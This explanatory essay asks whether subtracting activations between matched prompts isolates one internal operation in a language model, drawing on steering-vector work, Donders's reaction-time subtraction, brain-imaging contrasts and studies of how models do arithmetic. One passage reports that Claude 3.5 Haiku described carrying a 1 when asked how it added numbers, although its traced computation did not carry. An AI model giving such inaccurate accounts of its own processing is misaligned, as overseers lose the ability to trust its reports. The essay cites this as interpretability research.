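# Do differences in activations between matched prompts isolate a single operation in a language model?

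## What a difference in activations is taken to show

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting it one small piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, whose roles are not labeled. Researchers often investigate what some of them do by running the model on two closely matched prompts, one meant to call for a particular internal operation and one meant not to, and subtracting the second run's activations from the first's. Many treat the difference as the trace of the operation. Psychologists and brain researchers argued over this kind of inference long before anyone applied it to language models. The inference is valid only under certain conditions, and the difference alone doesn't show whether they are met.

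### Activations and where to read them

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary that can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, explains what happens inside a layer: attention moves information between token positions, and a smaller network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector, so every token position has a running sum that accumulates from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream, a view of the network that Akar takes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) and their *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Yan (2025),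 in *Addition in Four Movements*, writes the update in one line:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + gₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and gₗ is everything the layer's attention and MLP compute from their inputs. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the prediction.

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) studies two open models of modest size: Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and residual-stream vectors of 4,096 coordinates, and Gemma-4-12B, which has 48 layers and vectors of 3,840. Each coordinate is called a unit. For each token of a prompt, Qwen3-8B produces 36 × 4,096, or roughly 147,000, residual-stream numbers. A researcher comparing two prompts usually looks at only one layer and one token position. The last token of the prompt is a popular choice because the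 model predicts the first token of its answer from that position, and Yan uses it for addition problems. The choice of layer matters because information may be absent at layer 5, clear at layer 19 and faint near the output.

### The difference vector

Fix a layer and a position, and write h(p) for the activation that prompt p produces there. With one target prompt t and one baseline prompt b, the difference vector is simply

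v = h(t) − h(b)

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a procedure on this formula called Activation Addition. They pad the two prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, record the activations at a chosen layer and subtract one set from the other. They then scale the difference by a coefficient and add it to the residual stream while the model processes a third prompt. Their best-known pair is "Love" and "Hate". Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, but it produced a declaration of love when the vector was added.

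With a single pair, every peculiarity of the two prompts ends up in v. Contrastive Activation Addition, the method of Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averages over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h(tᵢ) − h(bᵢ))

The difference in activations is the mean activation in the target condition minus the mean activation in the baseline. Panickssery and colleagues took multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, and made two prompts from each question, identical except for the answer letter at the end. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it talk in slang, and its two prompts end with the letters for "yes" and "no". They subtract one prompt's activations at the letter from the other's, average the differences over hundreds of pairs, and add the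 resulting vector to the model's activations at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (acceptance of being changed) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

The method has hardly changed since. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) presents the one-pair and many-pair formulas as versions of one method. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) adds only that the position for extracting the vector and the position for injecting it are separate choices.

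Besides steering a model with such a difference, researchers use it to select units and interpret it as a list of words. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), for instance, compares grammatical with ungrammatical sentences and keeps the 1% of residual-stream units whose activation magnitudes differ most by a t-test, a procedure called a contrast localizer. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, reads the difference in vocabulary space by passing it through the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores.

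### Telling apart, representing, isolating

For example, to study carrying in addition, the target prompt could be "37 + 45 =" and the baseline "32 + 45 =". The prompts differ in one digit, but only the target requires carrying a one into the tens column, because its ones digits sum to 12 and the baseline's sum to 7. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look for mechanisms inside language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe the schoolbook procedure as a small causal model. The ones digits determine the last digit of the answer. If their sum exceeds 9, a carry variable switches from 0 to 1. The two tens digits and the carry variable together determine the tens digit of the answer, so 3 and 4 give 8 in the target and 7 in the baseline.

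Some models, such as Llama, produce an answer like 82 as one token, while others, such as Gemma and Qwen, produce it digit by digit. This makes little difference here, because the first answer token depends on the carry whether it is "82" or "8". A model that gets the sum right must therefore have accounted for the carry, in some form, by the end of the prompt, where it predicts that token.

Carrying is an operation, meaning a processing step that turns some internal contents into others. In 37 + 45, the contents are the digits 7 and 5, perhaps a flag that a carry is due, and the 8 in 82. An activation at one layer captures only contents, not the step that produced them. So even in the best case, a difference between two activations is evidence of an operation only through its results, and another process might have produced the same results. A model that had memorised 37 + 45 = 82 would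 hold the same 8 without carrying.

Claims based on a contrast differ considerably in strength. The weakest is that the two conditions can be told apart from the activations. Yan tested this for carrying in three-digit sums in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of the model's 32 layers, he trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activation at the last token whether the sum involves a carry at a given decimal place. Accuracy began to climb around layer 14 and came close to 100% by layer 19.

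A clear result like that is easy to produce. Two different prompts almost always give different activations, and a classifier can separate vectors with thousands of coordinates in many ways. Panickssery and colleagues noticed this in their own data, where the activations always fell into two groups according to whether the last token was "A" or "B", whatever behaviour the letter stood for. The activations began to group by behaviour as well only about a third of the way through the layers.

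A stronger claim is that the model represents a concept, here that something in its activations stands for "a carry is due" across many different sums. Yan takes probe accuracy at or near 100% as the sign of a clear and stable representation. This inference is doubtful for carrying in particular, because a linear classifier can work out the carry itself. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold, so if the activations contain the values of the two ones digits in a suitable form, it can add them and check whether the total exceeds 9. It will then detect carries perfectly even if the model does not represent them. Kean and Boix-Adsera make the general point that information can be decodable from a system that does not use it.

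The strongest of these claims, the isolation claim, is that the contrast has isolated an operation, so that the difference reflects only carrying. Neither of the weaker claims implies it. Mueller and colleagues found a case, also involving carrying, in which a weaker claim held but the isolation claim did not. They transplanted activations between runs of a Llama model (activation patching), at first using pairs of sums in which one carries and the other does not. A carry signal seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers. When they switched to randomly chosen pairs, in which the answer no longer changed along with the carry, the effect vanished. They think the signal was probably the tens digit of the answer, which had changed whenever the carry did in the first set of pairs. The prompts "37 + 45 =" and "32 + 45 =" have the same flaw, because their answers also differ in the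 tens digit (8 and 7).

Researchers do claim isolation, often in passing as they describe their method. Panickssery and colleagues write that by varying only the answer letter they "isolate the internal representation most related to the target behavior" and cancel out confounding variables. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), which looks for the parts of a model involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs, says that the target stimuli require the capacity of interest and the matched controls do not. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) state explicitly the premise that subtracting the activity common to both conditions "preserves only the significant and relevant activation", though their own experiments then gave them reason to doubt the method. Tuomi is more cautious. He says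 that the difference from a single pair reflects every way in which its two prompts differ, and that what a contrast brings out depends on its design.

### An additive account of the subtraction

*Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), a LessWrong post, sets out what the subtraction would have to remove when the goal is to isolate a topic. Suppose the average activation over many stories about sports is the sum of three vectors, sports + stories + centre, where centre is the average activation over ordinary text. Suppose also that the average over stories of all kinds is stories + centre. Subtracting the second average from the first then leaves only sports.

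The centre is a large part of the total. At the 29th of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, the average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all projected to almost the same words in the vocabulary, including "enormous" and "massive". After ojorgensen subtracted the centre, the lists separated, with "Elven" at the top for fantasy and "interstellar" high up for science fiction. The post offers this as anecdotal evidence, but Tuomi reports the same problem with unsubtracted activations in another model, and this problem explains why people subtract. The choice of baseline also matters. If love and hate are two directions and not opposite ends of one, then (love + centre) − (hate + centre) leaves love − hate, a vector for more love and also for less hate. The second component is there because the baseline contains the opposite content, and a baseline that merely lacked love would not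 add it.

The same accounting extends from topics to operations. Number the operations that a model might perform on a prompt, with carrying as operation 1, and write the activation as

h(p) = c + Σₖ wₖ(p)·uₖ + Σⱼₖ wⱼ(p)·wₖ(p)·uⱼₖ

The vector c is the same for every prompt under study. Each operation k contributes a vector uₖ, weighted by wₖ(p), the strength with which prompt p engages it. A weight of 0 means that the operation does not occur. The last sum contains the interactions, which are what pairs of operations contribute jointly beyond their separate contributions. The list of operations has to include many specific ones, with separate entries for registering that the first number ends in 7, registering that it ends in 2, and preparing "82" as the answer.

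The equation shows what a researcher has to assume when discarding all terms but one, but it is not a theory of how transformers work. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of attention and MLP sublayers, and an operation need not correspond to a sublayer. It may involve ten layers, each of which may also serve many other operations. What a layer adds also depends nonlinearly on everything in the stream before it. No experiment could refute the equation itself, because with enough interaction terms, including terms for three or more operations at once, it can fit any set of activations.

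Subtract the baseline b from the target t. The common part drops out, and what remains is

h(t) − h(b) = (w₁(t) − w₁(b))·u₁ + Σₖ (wₖ(t) − wₖ(b))·uₖ + the change in the interactions

where the sum now covers every operation except carrying. For the right-hand side to reduce to the carrying term alone, at full strength, four things must be true.

1. The target prompts require the operation, so that w₁(t) is above zero. If the model gets from "37 + 45 =" to 82 without carrying, the difference contains no trace of carrying, however cleanly the two conditions separate.
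2. The baseline does not perform the operation, so that w₁(b) is zero. A model might run the same carrying routine on "32 + 45 =" and arrive at a carry of 0. In that case the operation cancels out along with the common part.
3. Nothing else differs, so that wₖ(t) equals wₖ(b) for every other operation. The example already fails here, since the prompts contain a 7 and a 2 and their answers are 82 and 77.
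4. Adding the operation leaves the rest of the processing unchanged, so that the interaction vectors u₁ₖ are zero. This assumption has the name pure insertion.

Better matching of the prompts cannot guarantee the last of these conditions. If the first three hold, interactions among the other operations cancel because those operations have the same weights in both prompts. But carrying is absent from the baseline, so its interactions with the other operations remain in the difference as w₁(t)·Σₖ wₖ(t)·u₁ₖ. This remainder might include the change that a carry makes in the tens column, where it turns the result of adding 3 and 4 from 7 into 8.

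An example with two units shows how the errors behave. Suppose the common part is (5, 5), the target operation contributes (3, 0), and an unwanted difference in the target prompt contributes (0, 2). The baseline activation is then (5, 5) and the target activation is (8, 7). The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The two raw activations have a cosine of 0.998, so they point in nearly the same direction. Their difference is (3, 2), which has a cosine of 3/√13, or about 0.83, with the true direction of the operation, (3, 0).

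Whether a cosine of 0.83 is good enough depends on the purpose. Adding (3, 2) to the residual stream would still push it a long way in the right direction, so the error might not matter much for steering. For describing the operation, 0.83 is worse than it sounds, because the unwanted part makes up 4/13, nearly a third, of the vector's squared length. In a real model, nobody can compute this cosine because the true direction is unknown.

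Failures of these conditions also compound. If the baseline performs the operation at half strength and nothing else differs, the difference shrinks from (3, 0) to (1.5, 0) but keeps its direction. With the unwanted part included, the difference becomes (1.5, 2) and its cosine with the operation's direction falls to 0.6. If the baseline performs the operation in full, the difference is (0, 2) and the cosine is zero, although the vector still separates the two sets of prompts.

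Averaging over many pairs, as Contrastive Activation Addition does, removes only the unwanted differences that cancel across pairs. If the unwanted part is (0, 2) in half of the pairs and (0, −2) in the other half, it averages to zero. If it has the same sign in every pair, adding more pairs does not remove it. Carrying comes with a difference in digit size that does not cancel. Of the hundred possible combinations of two ones digits, 45 produce a carry, and the first digit averages 6.3 in those and 3.0 in the other 55. If an experimenter draws sums at random from the two groups, the ones digits will be larger on average in the target condition, and the difference vector will reflect digit size as well as any trace of carrying.

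## The subtraction method in psychology and brain imaging

Since the 1860s, researchers have tried to isolate mental operations by subtracting measurements in one condition from those in another. They began with reaction times and, in the 1980s, extended the method to images of brain activity. Most of the doubts about subtracting activations in a language model were first raised about reaction times or brain images.

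### Timing a mental act

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The Speed of Mental Processes"), tried to measure how long a thought takes. He couldn't work this out from a reaction time alone, because it covers every step between a stimulus and a response. He counted twelve steps, most of them in the sense organs, nerves and muscles, and had no way to time them individually. After allowing for conduction along the nerves, he could say that forming an idea and making a decision together took less than a tenth of a second, but he couldn't rule out that they took no time at all.

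Donders inserted an extra mental act into the task and measured how much longer the reaction took. In the first experiment, the subject had electrodes on both feet and answered each shock with the hand on the same side. He knew in one series which foot would be shocked, but not in the other. Not knowing added about 0.066 seconds, after a small correction for the slower left hand. Donders took this to be the time needed to recognise the side and direct the will to the matching hand, because he thought the process was otherwise the same in both series. He then did the same with speech, having one person call out a vowel and another repeat it as fast as possible. Donders himself needed 0.201 seconds on average when he knew which vowel was coming and 0.284 when it could be any of five, which put the inserted act at 0.083 seconds.

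That figure still covers two operations, identifying the vowel and selecting the response. A third task was meant to separate them. Psychologists label the tasks a, b and c:

- a: one known stimulus, always with the same response
- b: several possible stimuli, each with its own response
- c: several possible stimuli, only one of which calls for a response

In this scheme, c − a is the time it takes to identify the stimulus, and b − c is the time it takes to select a response. *Psychometrische Untersuchungen*, an early German study of reaction times, credits Donders with introducing this way of measuring discrimination. The scheme's clear weakness is that the subject must still decide whether to respond in task c. If that decision resembles selecting a response, some of the selection time is counted in c − a instead of b − c.

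The extra time also varied widely with the stimulus. Telling red light from white and answering with the correct hand added 0.154 seconds, more than twice as much as the task involving the feet. Reading one of five written vowels aloud added 0.170 seconds, twice as much as repeating one of five spoken vowels. If each subtraction had isolated the same act of deciding, the figures should have been closer together. Donders noticed the differences and asked what caused them.

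### The objection that the whole process changes

Donders had already criticized a subtraction by Hermann von Helmholtz, who measured the speed of signals in human nerves by stimulating the skin at two distances from the brain and attributing the entire difference in reaction time to the extra length of nerve. This works only if the brain takes equally long in both cases, which Donders thought unlikely. Similarly, a person with several things to do in a room will probably not take exactly the same time to reach the exit if he enters by a different door.

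The same objection applies to his own experiments. Only a subject who knows which foot will receive the shock can get the correct hand ready beforehand. The difference of 0.066 seconds therefore includes whatever time this preparation saved, as well as the time spent deciding.

Psychologists associate the general form of this objection with Oswald Külpe, who worked with Wilhelm Wundt in Leipzig and asked people to describe what went on in their minds during such tasks. The objection is that when the task changes, the subject attends to different things and prepares differently, so the whole process changes and there is no constant remainder to subtract. *Psychometrische Untersuchungen* gives an example from a method in which the subject always makes the same movement, but only after recognising the stimulus. The experimenter could get no results with this method. He suspected that he either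 moved before he had recognised anything or waited until he was clearly conscious of the stimulus, which added an act of reflection to the act of discrimination.

How much this objection weakens Donders's result depends on how much time preparation saved. If it saved two thousandths of a second, his result would stand, but if it saved fifty thousandths, most of the difference he measured would come from preparation. The objection doesn't include an estimate of the saving, and one can't be calculated from two reaction times alone.

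### Varying factors within one task

Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, reduces the method to three hypotheses about two processes, α and β: the first task uses α alone, the second uses the same α together with β, and the contributions of the two processes to the measurement add up. If all three are true, subtracting the first measurement from the second, M₂ − M₁, gives the contribution of β. But any two measurements have a difference, so obtaining one does not test the hypotheses.

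A test requires more tasks. Sternberg suggests finding a third that uses α and another process γ, and a fourth that uses α, β and γ. The hypotheses then predict

M₄ − M₃ = M₂ − M₁

because β should contribute the same amount whether or not γ is present. If the two differences disagree, at least one hypothesis is false.

The hypothesis that the processes' contributions add can fail even when the researcher has identified the processes correctly. Sternberg's example is a measurement that grows with the logarithm of neural activity. Suppose that β always contributes 10 units of activity. If α also contributes 10, the measured difference is log 20 − log 10, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. If α contributes 90, the difference is log 100 − log 90, or about 0.11, which is less than a sixth as large even though β still contributes 10 units.

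Sternberg had published an alternative in 1969, the additive-factors method, which involves only one task. The researcher varies two features of it, called factors, and checks whether their effects on reaction time add up. Write RT(i, j) for the reaction time with the first factor at level i and the second at level j, where 1 is easy and 2 is hard. If the task consists of stages that follow one another, and each factor affects a different stage, then

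RT(2, 2) − RT(1, 1) = [RT(2, 1) − RT(1, 1)] + [RT(1, 2) − RT(1, 1)]

If both factors affect the same stage, their joint effect will usually be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In an experiment by Smulders and colleagues that Sternberg describes, a digit on a screen told people which hand to use. Making the digit harder to read slowed them by 34 milliseconds, and requiring three keystrokes instead of one slowed them by 25. The interaction was only 2 milliseconds, with a standard error of 5. Electrical recordings from the scalp also showed separate effects. Making the digit harder to read lengthened the time before the motor cortex began to favour one hand, and requiring more keystrokes lengthened the time after that. Each change had almost no effect on the other interval.

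The method does not depend on pure insertion, because it doesn't add or remove a stage. The experiment is evidence that reading the digit and producing the response are separate parts of the process, each of which can change without the other. But it doesn't measure either part alone, because both occur in every condition.

The method also depends on the task staying the same as the factors vary, which can be hard to verify. Sternberg discusses a study by Pinel and colleagues in which people judged whether a number, shown in digits or as a written word, was larger or smaller than 65. The notation and the number's distance from 65 had almost perfectly additive effects on reaction time. In the brain scans, though, written words raised activity in some regions and lowered it in others, so people may have used one process to read digits and another to read words. If so, changing the notation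 replaced one operation with another, when the experimenters thought it adjusted a single one.

### Subtraction in the scanner

Brain imaging revived the comparison of tasks. In positron emission tomography (PET), researchers inject a radioactive tracer and follow it through the brain. Blood flow rises where neurons are more active, so researchers can subtract an image taken during one task from an image taken during another. The standard example is a 1988 study by Petersen, Fox and colleagues, *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*, which used a series of increasingly complex conditions.

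| Condition | Subtract | What should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a fixation point | | |
| See or hear single nouns | Fixation point | Perceiving words |
| Say each noun aloud | Seeing or hearing nouns | Producing speech |
| Say a fitting verb, such as "eat" for "cake" | Saying each noun aloud | Processing meaning |

Each condition serves as the target for one subtraction and the baseline for the next. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* points out that people keep thinking in words while they rest, so even the lowest baseline includes some mental activity.

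The last subtraction is the easiest to doubt. Petersen and colleagues attributed the remaining activity in the left frontal lobe to processing the meaning of words. But someone who says "cake" aloud probably understands the word without trying to. If so, the baseline already includes some processing of meaning, and the subtraction removes it. Finding a verb also involves more than processing meaning. The speaker has to search memory, choose "eat" over "bake", and avoid repeating the word just presented. The frontal activity could come from any of these, or simply from the greater effort.

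Friston and Price, in *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), call this kind of design an elaboration of Donders's method. They describe the belief that the activation belongs to the added process as their own "first misconception", because the added process may change the existing ones. Many researchers have since turned to designs with more conditions, including cognitive conjunctions, which are used to find activation common to several comparisons. But *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on measuring brain activity with light, still teaches simple subtraction as a useful starting point and suggests trying several control conditions.

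*What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* (2005) argues that if two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain, at least one mental function differs between them. Even this inference assumes that functions map onto brain structures systematically, which the article calls a working hypothesis. The isolation claim is stronger, since it requires that exactly one function differs and also identifies that function.

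### Which contrasts could identify an operation

In *Experimental design and interpretation of functional neuroimaging studies of cognitive processes* (2009), David Caplan argues that a common design, which contrasts qualitatively different representations that the mind processes at parallel stages, can never identify the neural basis of a cognitive operation. He finds it easier to interpret contrasts between representations that the mind computes in immediately successive steps, or between representations of the same kind that differ by degree within a single stage.

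The additive account in the previous section suggests why the first design fails. Suppose one condition presents faces and the other houses, and each kind of picture has its own recognition process. Subtracting houses from faces leaves the face process minus the house process, because neither condition is the other with an operation removed. A region that serves both processes equally will not appear in the result, even if it does most of the processing.

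By this standard, some of the best-known contrasts in language models could not identify an operation either. "Love" and "Hate" are alternatives, and so are the answers for and against being changed that Panickssery and colleagues compared. The resulting vectors may still steer a model well, but the objection is to treating them as evidence of a particular process. That objection doesn't depend on measuring blood flow, so it also applies to activations.

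When a task consists of successive steps, the baseline should go through the same steps as the target but stop one short. This is hard to arrange in a transformer because the model never stops just before carrying. Given "32 + 45 =", it goes on to prepare an answer, and the subtraction includes that work too. A prompt for only the sum of the ones digits would leave out the carry, but it would also change the answer.

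A contrast by degree avoids the problem of stopping early because it doesn't need a baseline without the operation. For example, a researcher could compare long sums with one, two and three carries and look for activations that change steadily with the number of carries. But sums with more carries would again tend to have larger digits, and a steady change could reflect either the carrying itself or a count of the carries needed.

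### What changes with a language model

The older difficulties with measurement largely disappear in language models. Donders took 0.180 seconds to repeat a known vowel in his first experiments and 0.201 seconds in later ones. This drift was a quarter of the size of the effect he wanted to measure, though it affected both conditions and the difference between them hardly changed. A model with fixed weights gives the same activations every time it receives the same prompt, apart from small rounding errors. Fatigue and practice don't change them, and earlier runs affect later ones only if someone includes them in the prompt. The remaining variation comes from the choice of prompts.

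This does not answer Külpe's objection. Changing a word early in a prompt can change the activations at every later position, because attention carries information forward. A phrase such as "remember to carry" might change how the model processes the digits, much as knowing which foot will be stimulated changes how a person prepares.

A researcher with access to a language model can also read every unit separately at every layer. In a brain image, the smallest element, a voxel, pools the activity of many neurons, and Sternberg warns that increases and decreases within one voxel can cancel and hide a real effect. Averaging a model's activations over prompts can still cancel a real effect.

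Brain researchers usually take more blood flow as a sign that a region is more involved, but a unit's activation can't be read this way because it can be negative. A change from −3 to −5 lowers the value without meaning that the unit contributes less. Comparing magnitudes does not solve this, because a unit at −4 in the baseline and +4 in the target has the same magnitude in both, although it may be the unit that matters most. Later layers also respond to combinations of units, so a direction in the whole vector can carry information that no single unit shows.

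The assumption that contributions add seems better justified for the residual stream than for blood flow. Sternberg points out that signals from electrical sources add at the scalp as a matter of physics, so experimenters don't need to test the assumption there. The outputs of a transformer's sublayers similarly add because of its architecture, but the contributions of individual operations may not.

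The largest practical advantage of studying a language model rather than a brain is that researchers can intervene on it precisely. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* (Jun and Yoo, 2018) describes cognitive subtraction as manipulating the effect and observing the cause, since the experimenter changes the mental task and watches the brain. Researchers can also act on the brain directly, but only crudely. Friston and Price report that some patients could still read after damage to either one of two pathways, while a patient with damage to both could not. Researchers have to wait for patients like these, but in a model they can remove any combination of components in an afternoon and then restore them.

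Intervening on a component does not show which operation it performs, however. Sternberg illustrates this with an experiment by Merabet and colleagues, who used magnetic pulses to disturb parts of the cortex before people judged patterns of raised dots by touch. Disturbing the area for touch made judgments of roughness less sensitive, and disturbing the visual area made judgments of distance less sensitive. Each had little effect on the other judgment. But each judgment might involve moving the fingers, forming an impression of the pattern, extracting the relevant dimension and turning it into a number. The experiment doesn't show which of these operations depended on the disturbed area, or whether the list is correct.

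Such a list is called a task analysis, and a contrast is hard to interpret without one. *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* argues that researchers who want to locate a mental subsystem have to define it independently of the brain images, because they need the definition to interpret them. Psychologists can draw on a century of behavioural experiments and on what people report about their own thinking, but Sternberg suspects that a person who practises one task intensively may still develop routines peculiar to that task. A language model has had an enormous amount of practice at predicting text, and it need not have learned to add numbers as schoolchildren do. The schoolbook procedure for 37 + 45 is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and conclusions from a contrast based on it are uncertain too.

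## Whether the target prompts require the operation

If a model answers "37 + 45 =" with 82 without carrying, no choice of baseline can make the difference in activations reflect carrying. Even the contrasts that Caplan considers interpretable depend on the assumption that the model performs the operation on the target prompts. One way to defend this assumption is the necessary-operation criterion, which is met when the system under study cannot do the task without the operation.

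### What "necessary" can mean

People call an operation necessary for a task in at least three senses:

- Task necessity: no method at all solves the task without the operation.
- Model necessity: this model, given these prompts, does not solve the task without the operation.
- Component necessity: removing a particular part of the model damages its performance.

The isolation claim requires model necessity, because the weight w₁(t) describes what one model does with one set of prompts. An analysis of the task can establish task necessity at most, and it rarely establishes even that. It can usually show only what information a system must use. The two sums above have different answers and differ in a single digit, so any system that gets both right must use that digit. The system need not carry, though, because it could look up both answers in a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from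 0 to 99.

A model may also need the operation for only some of the target prompts. If it carries on 60% of them and recalls the answer on the rest, the average difference contains the carrying vector at only 60% of its size, while any unwanted difference that all the pairs share stays at full size.

Component necessity is the easiest kind to test, but it doesn't show whether a prompt requires the operation. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that arithmetic in Llama-3-8B collapsed when they stopped tokens from attending to the marker at the start of the text. The model depends on this marker even though it is the same in every prompt, contains nothing about the numbers, and isn't where the adding happens. A model may also lose a part that it normally uses and still perform well, like Friston and Price's patients with two reading pathways.

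### Three routes to 82

Besides carrying by the schoolbook procedure, a model could recall 82 as a memorised fact.

A less obvious method combines an approximate size with an exact last digit. The sum of 37 and 45 is roughly 40 + 45, or 85, and a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 gives a number ending in 2. The number closest to 85 that ends in 2 is 82. A model can compute the estimate and the last digit at the same time because neither depends on the other.

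The estimate has to take some account of the ones digits. The sums 37 + 45 and 31 + 41 have the same tens digits, and both answers end in 2, but the first is 82 and the second is 72. An estimate from the tens digits alone could not separate them. Whether the estimate therefore involves carrying depends on the definition. If carrying means any process by which large ones digits raise the tens digit, every correct method carries, so evidence of carrying can't show which method the model uses. If it means detecting that the ones digits add up to at least 10 and then adding one to the tens column, the approximate method does not carry. Under this narrower definition, the claim that activation differences isolate carrying is interesting, but it is also much easier to get wrong.

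### How language models add

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced its MLPs with a substitute made of features, components that tend to respond to one recognisable property of the text, and followed how the features influenced one another. They found two parallel routes. On the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, the endings 6 and 9 activated an entry in a kind of lookup table, which led to features for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Neither route they found carries a 1 into the tens column. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence that it met the criterion.

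The substitute produced the same output as the original model only about half the time, so it may work differently. But the researchers also tested the lookup entry in a text where the model had to predict a year. Replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the entry supplies the last digit.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a related conclusion about four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used activation patching to find the components that affect answers to short problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the middle and late MLPs produce the answer. The researchers then replaced the activations of all other components with their averages. Support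 for the correct answer stayed at 0.96, on a scale where 0 is the model with every component averaged and 1 is the intact model.

Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. Many responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one such rule. The model answers 158 because many rules each add a little to that number's score, which the researchers call a bag of heuristics. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on other prompts.

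This is better evidence against the recall of whole sums than against carrying. Nikankin and colleagues based their rules on patterns they could recognise in single neurons, so they could have missed a carrying step spread over many neurons. Their models also read 226 as one token, and the researchers accept that models which read each digit separately might work differently.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It does not add on a twelve-month clock, although the task suggests that method and earlier work had found that models represent months in a circle. When the researchers transplanted the relevant activations from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model gave the predicted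 sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

In what the researchers call base-10 addition, the model effectively adds angles rather than columns of digits. It represents a number by its position on several circles, including circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36°, so the 7 of 37 is at 252° and the 5 of 45 is at 180°. They add up to 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2. The full turn corresponds to the carry in column addition, but the position on the circle is the same with or without it. On the circle of period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so 37 and 45 are at 133.2° and 162° and add up to 295.2°, the position of 82.

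The larger circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but 81 and 82 are only 3.6° apart on it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the work, suggests that the smaller circles help because the large ones are imprecise. If so, the model, like Haiku, gets an approximate size from one source and an exact remainder from another.

Feucht and colleagues traced most of this computation to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Zeroing those neurons reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the rest of that MLP reduced it only to 86%. However, they had to enlarge the circular components tenfold to change the model's answers by moving its position on the circles, so the model probably relies on more than the circles.

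Researchers still disagree about how to describe the method models use for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, attribute a single algorithm to three mid-sized models, which combine numbers arranged on a helix. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic patterns as only part of the explanation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for separate digit positions, which is closer to working column by column on paper, though that method still needs a way to carry between columns. Both that paper and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describe a unified account of model arithmetic as an open problem.

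For Haiku and for Llama on short sums, the evidence favours methods that don't carry in the narrow sense. Yan's near-perfect probes for carrying in Llama-3-8B-Instruct don't contradict this, since a probe can compute the carry itself. In such a model, a contrast between "37 + 45 =" and "32 + 45 =" would mostly pick up differences in last digit and size, which a researcher who assumed the model carries would mislabel as carrying.

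### Stories about false beliefs

Suppose that Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them to a bag, and Anna comes back. A model is asked where she will look for them, and the correct answer is the drawer. Researchers who search for the parts of a model that reason about beliefs, as in *On Emergent Social World Models*, assume that answering such questions requires working out what Anna believes. But a model could also answer correctly by following a rule about the wording. The table shows how well three rules would work on this story and two variants.

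| Rule | Anna is away | Anna watches | Anna is away, but Ben tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the first location | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Name the first location if Anna leaves, otherwise the last | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Keep track of what Anna has seen and heard | Right | Right | Right |

The rule in the middle row doesn't involve beliefs, yet it gives the correct answer for both the original story and the usual matched control, in which Anna stays and watches.

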